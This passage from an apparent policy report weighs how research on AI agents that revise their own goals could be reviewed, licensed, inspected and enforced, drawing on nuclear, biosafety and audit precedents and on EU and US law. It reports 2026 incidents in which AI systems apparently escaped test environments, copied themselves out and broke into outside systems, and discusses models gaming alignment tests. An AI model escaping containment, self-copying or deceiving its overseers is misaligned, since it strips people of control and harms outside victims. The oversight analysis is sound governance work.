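Larger panels would make fewer mistakes. If each protocol has a right answer and each reviewer independently finds it 77% of the time, a single reviewer would be wrong in 23% of cases, a majority of three in about 13%, and a majority of five in about 8%. Real panels would do worse, because people with similar training make similar mistakes and panel members influence one another in meetings. Members should therefore write down their verdicts and reasons before they talk.

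The same assumption shows why a company should not choose its own reviewer. If it took an unsafe protocol to three reviewers in turn, the chance that at least one would approve it would be

1 − 0.77³ ≈ 0.54

or 54%. Something similar happened in 2009, when investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a medical device and sent a plan for testing it on patients to three private ethics boards. Two rejected the plan, but the third approved it. A public register of refusals would make this kind of shopping around harder.

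AI reviewers would not solve the problem yet. Sarah Wang reran the TASTE test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). AI may help find missing information in a protocol, but these results are a good reason not to give it a vote.

### Company committees and private auditors

Four kinds of reviewer could make the decision.

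| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Company committee or internal audit team | The company, through its managers or board | Whatever the company lets it stop |
| Private auditor | Usually the company | Nothing directly, though it can withhold approval |
| Committee like those for pathogen research | The institution doing the research, with some outside members | A project, before or after it starts |
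| State regulator with inspectors on site | The government, often using fees from the industry | Any activity that needs its permission |

A company's own reviewers know its systems and can see its secrets without special arrangements. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that reports to the board, so that the managers it examines do not control it. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Matthew Ege, 2015) found less misconduct at companies with better internal audit teams, although good management may explain both.

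Internal auditors are also under pressure. In Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg's survey, *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), 55% of chief auditors in North America said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding. Reviewers may also not use the powers they have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, can ask for an external review of its risk report. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

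Private auditors are further from the company's managers but may depend on them for work. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher.

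For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as complying with the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most. Checking an AI system's goals is much harder than repeating a chimney measurement, so a central fund alone might achieve less.

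### Biosafety committees and US pathogen policy

US institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with engineered genetic material must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, including two or more who represent the local community and have no other connection with the institution. Members may not review projects in which they take part or have a direct financial interest. Researchers need the committee's approval before they begin riskier experiments.

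These committees have varied widely in how well they work. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked committees across the country for their minutes. Its report, *Mandate for Failure*, describes committees that seldom or never met and others that would not release their records. The group's later requests helped reveal that Texas A&M University had not told federal authorities about a laboratory worker who caught brucellosis in 2006. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the university's work with dangerous pathogens in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post their committees' minutes online.

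Local committees can also miss risks that extend far beyond their institution. In 2011, teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands reported altering H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. A national advisory board debated whether journals should publish the details, but by then the experiments were finished. For research on goal revision, a review at publication would also come too late to contain anything.

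The US government later added federal review for some of the most dangerous work. Under a 2017 framework, the health department reviewed projects that its funding agencies expected to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the framework did not define "reasonably anticipate", its test for which projects needed review, so agencies could interpret it differently. A broader 2024 policy would have had institutions identify risky projects and send the most dangerous ones for federal review.

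Current policy starts from an executive order issued on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they missed the deadline. Institutions that break the new rules may lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences grants for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy to cover research done without federal money, which earlier policies had largely left out.

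That gap would matter even more in AI, because the company in the example project would fund its own research. The committees' outside members and published minutes are worth copying. But a committee appointed by the company should not have the final decision on a Tier 4 project, and the rules need to apply to research regardless of who funds it.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, traditionally at least two at each operating site. The inspectors are federal employees, and the NRC recovers most of its budget through fees it sets itself. Federal rules require plants to give the inspectors office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

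Resident inspectors report problems to the NRC and do not give orders to reactor operators. The NRC can order a shutdown, as it did in 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

But having inspectors on site does not guarantee that the regulator will act. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs strongly influenced this decision. The agency had also, in effect, demanded absolute proof of danger before ordering a shutdown. Rules for AI research should put the burden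 of proof on the company, so that doubt about whether a system is still contained is enough to stop a run.

The effect of resident inspectors is hard to measure in a controlled study because all operating US nuclear plants have them. But research on banks shows that the choice of regulator matters. Many US banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

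In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators such as METR with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot opt out of legally required supervision. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but less so of METR's work. METR has employee-like access that resembles a resident inspector's at a nuclear plant, but no public authority backs it.

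For the example project, the best arrangement would combine several of these reviewers. The company's internal audit team would check the protocol before submission and watch the run daily. A state body would appoint an expert panel, make the final decision and keep an inspector at the facility with authority to pause the agents immediately. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have less power than this, but pausing a computer experiment is usually safe, while an abrupt order to a reactor operator might not be. The panel could choose private auditors to do technical work for it.

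### Protecting reviewers' independence

Reviewers should publicly disclose shares, grants, free services, recent jobs and close personal relationships connected with any company they review. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should hold no shares in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which has been its commercial partner since December 2025. A rule that covered only shares would not cover this significant connection.

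Free services are harder to classify. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies give it access to their models and credits to run them. Gyges argues that the credits are worth millions of dollars and so make METR financially dependent on the companies. METR could probably pay for some of the credits, since it says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The roughly $400,000 in credits that the outside investigators used at OpenAI would be less than 1% of that. Even if it paid, METR would still depend on the companies for access unless it had a legal right to it.

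Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make its effects worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who gained from high guesses gave more inflated advice when they had to disclose that incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A reviewer with a serious conflict should therefore not take part in the review.

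Waiting periods can reduce the temptation for reviewers to favor a company that might later hire them. A US law passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if someone who worked on that company's audit for the firm has taken a senior financial post there within the past year. The law also requires the partner leading a company's audit to hand the role to someone else after five years. A similar waiting period for AI could bar reviewers from working for a company for a year after judging its protocols. A longer ban would offer more protection but could put off the best candidates, especially since a year away from the field makes someone's knowledge out of date.

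The review body should set the fees and assign the reviewers, as in Gujarat. If companies chose and paid their own reviewers, a reviewer known for refusing protocols might run short of work. Every company that does regulated research could instead pay a levy into a common fund, whether or not reviewers approve its projects.

The reviewers also need someone to check them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US companies. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although the board selects many audits because they look risky. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not, and found that those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their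 clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive.

A similar board could accredit AI reviewers by sending them invented protocols with known faults, much as GAO tested the ethics boards. Reviewers who kept missing a shared password or an unmonitored connection would lose their accreditation. This would also help address a concern raised by Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

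Finally, the review body should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help thieves or rivals. A company could appeal to a different panel, but it could not start or resume the work during the appeal. Employees and dissenting reviewers should also be able to appeal against an approval, because otherwise the second panel would correct only decisions that were too strict.

### Are there enough reviewers without ties to the companies?

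Most people who understand leading AI models well work or used to work for the companies that build them, or have friends there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office is in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, thinks METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands of employees. If the rules excluded everyone with a connection to the companies, the remaining reviewers might be independent but easy to mislead.

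Dividing the review work would help. Network engineers, security specialists and nuclear inspectors can judge wiring, passwords, alarms and shutdown procedures even if they have never trained a leading model. A panel could include one or two specialists with declared industry ties who answer questions but do not vote. Universities and government institutes could supply other specialists, and the review body could train its own staff, as the NRC does.

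The staffing may also be manageable. Suppose five reviewers each spend ten working days on the example project's initial approval and two days on each of its five re-approvals. At 100 person-days per project, twenty such projects a year would take 2,000 person-days, or about nine full-time reviewers working 220 days each. Even with inspectors, auditors and appeal panels added, the total would be far smaller than the staff of a leading AI company.

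These replies work well for containment but less well for judging whether an agent's goals have changed. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests, and a newly trained inspector would find this no easier. On such questions, reviewers may have to depend on a few specialists with ties to the industry. The review body could choose specialists with ties to different companies and publish their disagreements. If it still could not find enough people to judge a Tier 4 project, the project should wait.

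## What do laws and company policies already require, and how could the rules be enforced?

Reviewers can refuse a project only if the law gives them that power, and as of December 2026 no known law does so for research on open-ended goal revision. Existing rules cover parts of the three requirements, and many of these rules concern models a company intends to release.

| Rule | Secure facility | Outside audit | Independent approval of the research | When the main duties begin |
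|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Security for the model and its hardware, but no special site | Outside evaluators in most cases; the regulator can also test models | None | Mostly when a model goes on the EU market, arguably earlier |
| California's SB 53 | The developer describes how it protects unreleased weights | None required | None | Before release for some duties, including those on internal use |
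| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | None required | None | As in California, but only from January 1, 2027 |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | Text not public | Government access to models | None known | Up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls of the company's choice | An auditor hired by the company | None | Not tied to release |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | The company's own security standards | By invitation | The company decides | Before release for some work |

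Release is a convenient starting point for regulators because it is a public event with a date, a product and customers. Research has none of these, and some of it, like the example project, never leads to a release.

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a comment on a US Senate bill, the research institute MIRI argues that unless companies have to disclose their work, the government can't confidently know what capabilities they are creating until they release a model. MIRI wants companies to report before training begins and before they use a system internally. Research on goal revision would need a third report, at the start of any run in which a system may rewrite its objectives, because a company could start such a run with a model it had trained and reported long before.

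### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers of these rules. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Companies that provide the most advanced ones must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and hacking among the risks.

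Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

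Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. It treats a model that copies itself to outside systems or commits sabotage as an insider threat, and suggests sandboxes as a defence. The code comes closer to requiring containment than any other rule in the table, but it doesn't call for an air gap or for permission to start an experiment.

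The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, and running 200 agents on it for 60 days would add less than half a percent. The Commission can designate a smaller model as advanced, but it would have to know that the model existed.

### The dispute over the research exemption

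The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The 2026 intrusions raised the question of what this exemption covers.

Lawyers argued in October that the Act doesn't cover the intrusions because they happened during testing, which is exempt (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

On the other reading, a company has to assess its models' risks even while it is experimenting with them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act's wording gives this reading some support, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. The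 word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and count the provider's later versions as the same model.

The second reading is fairly persuasive if the company already sells the underlying model in Europe. It is much weaker if nobody outside the company has used the model, since the company may not count as its provider. The example project could fall into either case. Even if the Act covered the project, the Commission would judge the company's risk assessment, and the company could still start without approval.

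The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6. According to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises, OpenAI and Anthropic each handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wants to know whether the intrusions reached any organisations in the EU.

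Bloomberg reported on December 4 that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

Politics may affect how the EU enforces its rules on AI models. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, worries that the US administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American business (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026)). President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law.

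### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers some internal company work that the EU exemption may leave unregulated. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

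SB 53's main weakness is that each developer writes its own framework. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules but can't reject them as inadequate, and the company can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The reporting schedule is also too slow for short projects. If the example project began just after one summary, it would end about a month before the next one.

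New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a supervisory office within the state's financial regulator.

### Voluntary rules in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the framework, although advocacy groups asked it to in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The public therefore can't tell whether it covers security or outside review. Access shortly before release also wouldn't help the government oversee a project that never leads to a release.

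The June order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, regard the administration's approach as licensing in effect.

In September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord of fewer than 400 words. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. The accord also asks companies to make sure their systems don't hack others "in unintended ways" (AFP, 2026, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*). Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord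 to 'self-police' AI development*).

The six companies have since agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board review by then (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But there is no date for finishing an audit, no clear penalty for missing a deadline, and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls should cover (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

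The accord isn't tied to a product's release, so an auditor could look at research. But each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, the arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to file false pollution reports.

### Company policies as rules

Companies know about their own research before anyone else, so their policies can cover it earlier than most laws. Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already cover some work before release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

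Treating these policies as rules is a problem because the company writes them, decides whether it has complied and can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had good reasons for revising theirs in 2026, but if a law had set the requirements, they would have needed someone else's agreement to change them.

SB 53 gives the policies some legal force, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. This could also encourage companies to promise less, since a violation is very hard to prove if a company has committed only to "appropriate" testing rather than to testing every revised agent.

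### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals for regulating leading AI developers were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft called the Great American AI Act could have overridden three states' laws on leading developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

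The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The original version, introduced in July, combined independent audits and incident reports with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

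The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, published on December 2. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

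Of the three, the SAFE draft would do the most for research on goal revision. Its evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, with legal backing that METR's staff at Anthropic don't have. The draft would also let the government require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

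A limit on capabilities would not limit goals, since an agent could adopt a new objective every day without becoming more capable. The oversight clause is more useful because the regulator could use it to require a person to read each revision before the agent acts on it. A company might try to avoid the rules by calling the example project an experiment rather than an internal deployment, so the definition of deployment should include any run in which a covered model has tools.

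Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately. Passage is far from certain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then has to start again.

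How well such a law works could depend on details such as what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed regulator would therefore approve models by default, whereas a late decision on the example project would halt it.

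Anthropic circulated its own bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. In a September letter to Senate leaders, advocacy groups asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

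### Licences for sites and projects

The US rules for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins are a good model for a licence. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it acquires any organism or toxin on an official list. The registration covers a particular site and specifies the organisms, the work and the people with access. The government screens those people. The registration lasts at most three years, and inspectors can arrive without notice. Possessing a listed organism without registering is a crime.

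An AI law could similarly license the site for a few years and require separate approval for each project. Inspectors would then not have to survey the walls and wiring again whenever a company proposed a new experiment. A university could also run an approved project at another organization's licensed site.

Possession is harder to control in AI than it is with viruses. Chips and models are ordinary commercial goods, and the same computer can run a goal-revising agent or a weather forecast. The offence would have to be running a covered project without a licence, which leaves much less for an inspector to find than stored viruses do.

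Licensed sites are easier to police if inspectors visit unannounced. Suppose the company in the example project switched off its monitoring on 6 of the 60 days. Three visits on random days would have a 28% chance of falling on at least one of those days, and ten visits would have a 68% chance. An inspector based at the site, as proposed for Tier 4, would do better than either. Random visits might be enough for Tier 3, especially if inspectors also checked the logs for gaps.

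### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Current reporting laws define incidents too narrowly for this research. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most categories of critical safety incident require that someone has already died or been hurt. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so California may not have been entitled to a report.

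The EU's code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. It is still unsettled whether the Act required OpenAI to do so, because the research exemption is disputed.

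It is unclear whether US companies now have a federal duty to report. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an article on a news-summary site, describes a mandatory reporting rule announced on October 9, with unspecified penalties. No official text is available to confirm the rule, and coverage of the White House accord in December still described it as voluntary.

A secure facility should report within hours whenever an AI system gets past any barrier, even if the system stays inside the building. US nuclear plants have one hour to notify the regulator after declaring an emergency, and four or eight hours for many lesser events. Staff also need a reason to report near misses that embarrass them. In US aviation, pilots can report confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

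Whistleblowers may be outsiders' only source of information about a secret project. SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintained the package servers might not qualify, even though OpenAI's message boards appeared on that kind of system. The law should also protect contractors, since the Anthropic and Google intrusions began in an outside supplier's test environments. EU whistleblower law already protects contractors and former staff, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

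The chance that someone reports an illegal project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64% for a team of 20 but only 14% for a team of three. Colleagues often share loyalties, so the real figure for the larger team is probably lower. Financial rewards might encourage more people to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

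### Finding an unlicensed project

Records of computing use are good at revealing who trains large models. Training the 100-billion-weight model in 60 days would take

6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 5,184,000) ≈ 2,900 chips

at the same chip speed as before (5,184,000 is the number of seconds in 60 days). An order for 2,900 advanced chips leaves a trail of invoices, and the chips need a data centre with a large power supply.

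The example project would need about 12 chips to run its agents on the finished model. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is 0.012% of the total, far too little to notice in an electricity bill. A cloud company that rented out the chips would know who was paying for them, but not necessarily what the programs were doing.

Regulators should therefore start with the developers they can find. They could require every developer of a high-grade model to list the places where it runs and the projects that may change its objectives, then have auditors compare the list with logs, power meter readings and staff accounts. They could also require cloud companies to ask customers who run such models whether they have a licence. Investigators could search for job advertisements, grant applications and research papers that describe covered work.

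Sales records don't always show where chips end up. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that chips the company had shipped to a customer called Megaspeed were diverted to China. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, Hashim and colleagues report. If regulators can't track shipments that large, they are very unlikely to be able to track a dozen chips.

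Victims won't reliably expose a project either, as Anthropic's intrusions showed.

Several kinds of project would probably escape notice:

- a few people running a downloaded model on their own chips, who publish nothing;
- a project inside a large company that looks like ordinary use of agents;
- a project that divides its work among cloud accounts in several countries;
- a system that can rewrite its objectives because of a default setting, without its owner realising that this counts as covered research.

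The last of these may be the most common, and education would reduce it more than inspection would. For example, OpenClaw's users could get a warning before an agent gains permission to edit its own instructions.

The rules would be harder to enforce for models that people can download. If a model is dangerous enough to need a secure facility for this research, publishing its weights would let anyone do the research without one. A licensing law would also have to restrict the release of high-grade weights, and it could not recall copies that people had already made.

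### Penalties

A fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation. If regulators caught one offender in ten, the expected fine for a violation would be at most $60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California.

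Suspending a site's licence would usually work better than a fine, because it stops the dangerous activity and delays the company's work. If regulators found that a company had concealed a goal-revision project, they could suspend approval of all its goal-revision projects. They could also require a named executive to certify that the company's list of projects is complete. US law already requires executives to certify company financial reports, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false one can face up to ten years in prison.

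Fines set as a percentage of sales would do little to deter a small group with no sales, so deliberate unlicensed work with a high-grade model would need to be a criminal offence. An accidental breach that the group reports promptly should carry a much lighter penalty, or people would hide their mistakes.

The SAFE draft's liability rule would put more pressure on developers because victims could sue without waiting for a regulator. But it would do little if victims couldn't trace a copy of an agent to its developer, or if the harm exceeded the developer's assets.

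### What countries could verify about each other

In 2026, leading scientists called for a new international body to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Such a body could check compliance with some parts of a shared rule much better than with others.

Enforcing AI rules is usually compared to enforcing nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects declared sites and accounts for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and take large plants to produce. Large AI training runs are somewhat similar because they need thousands of advanced chips. Satellites can find big data centres, and inspectors could count the chips inside.

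Inspectors might also be able to check what the chips had been used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the results matched the snapshots. The method is designed for large training runs, and it requires special features in the chips and access to a sample of them.

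Research on goal revision looks more like biological weapons research, which can take place in a small laboratory with ordinary equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspection system, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

Counting chips would not solve this, because even a count accurate to within 1% at a 100,000-chip site would leave an uncertainty of 1,000 chips, enough for more than 80 copies of the example project. Inspectors from one country would also find it hard to establish what objectives another country's AI agents were pursuing, since even the developer's own staff may struggle to do that.

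Countries could more realistically agree to inspections of declared facilities. Foreign inspectors could trace the cables, test the air gap, measure the power supply and watch a shutdown drill without seeing the weights or the research. They could also compare the model's digital fingerprint with the one recorded in the project's approval. If a government suspected an undeclared project, it would need the right to demand visits to other sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency sought such wider access after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, but the agreement that grants it applies only to countries that accept it.

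## What would the rules cost, and what are the objections to them?

The example project would need about 12 chips for 60 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost roughly $50,000. Many university departments could afford that, but the secure facility would cost far more.

### Building and running a facility

No known source gives a price for a facility designed for research on open-ended goal revision. The nearest estimates are for sites that run finished models securely. IFP, an American think tank, quotes RAND's estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger site. The lowest of these figures is 740 times the cost of the example project's computing. The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) relies on fixed software, few connections and strict limits on who may enter. Agents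 that rewrite their own code would need a more flexible design, so a facility for them could cost more.

The rooms are probably not the main expense. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts large rooms for classified government work at about $500 per square foot, and small or complicated ones often at more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a similar range. At $1,000 per square foot, a 2,000-square-foot room would cost around $2 million. Converting an existing data centre may cost more, because security is cheaper to build in at the start than to add later, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

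Running costs have to be estimated from those of biology laboratories. High-containment laboratories spend an estimated 10% to 15% of their construction cost on maintenance every year, according to *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. At that rate, maintaining the proof-of-concept facility would cost $3.7 million to $7.5 million a year. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take about ten staff, adding $2 million a year if each costs $200,000. If the facility lasted ten years and hosted five projects a year, each project's share of construction, maintenance and staffing would be about $1.9 million to $2.9 million. That is still 40 to 60 times the cost of the computing, but a large research grant could cover it.

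The leading companies could easily pay. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre as $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run, so RAND's larger secure site would add 1% or less. A law that also required the highest security for training leading models would cost much more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale sites of that kind to cost tens of billions of dollars.

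### Reviews, audits and waiting

There is no known published price for an audit of a leading AI company either. As a rough guide to the cost of reviewers, IFP's proposal would give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, 184 staff and $84 million a year, or about $457,000 a year per person, including everything they need to do the work. At that rate, the 100 person-days of review estimated for the example project would cost a little over $200,000. An audit could cost more, since the outside investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing on a single incident.

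The rules would also delay research. At the University of California San Diego, studies on people that also needed a biosafety committee's approval spent a median of 118 days in ethics review, according to *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*. That is almost twice the length of the example project. Approval took longer when a study needed more additional committees, and San Diego used more of them than comparable universities did. A single body that handled the whole review might be faster.

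Nuclear licensing is slower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2025 the president ordered it to decide such applications within 18 months. High-containment laboratories also take years to design, build and commission (Tradeline 2020). The AI security task force behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard wants companies to prepare early enough that they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

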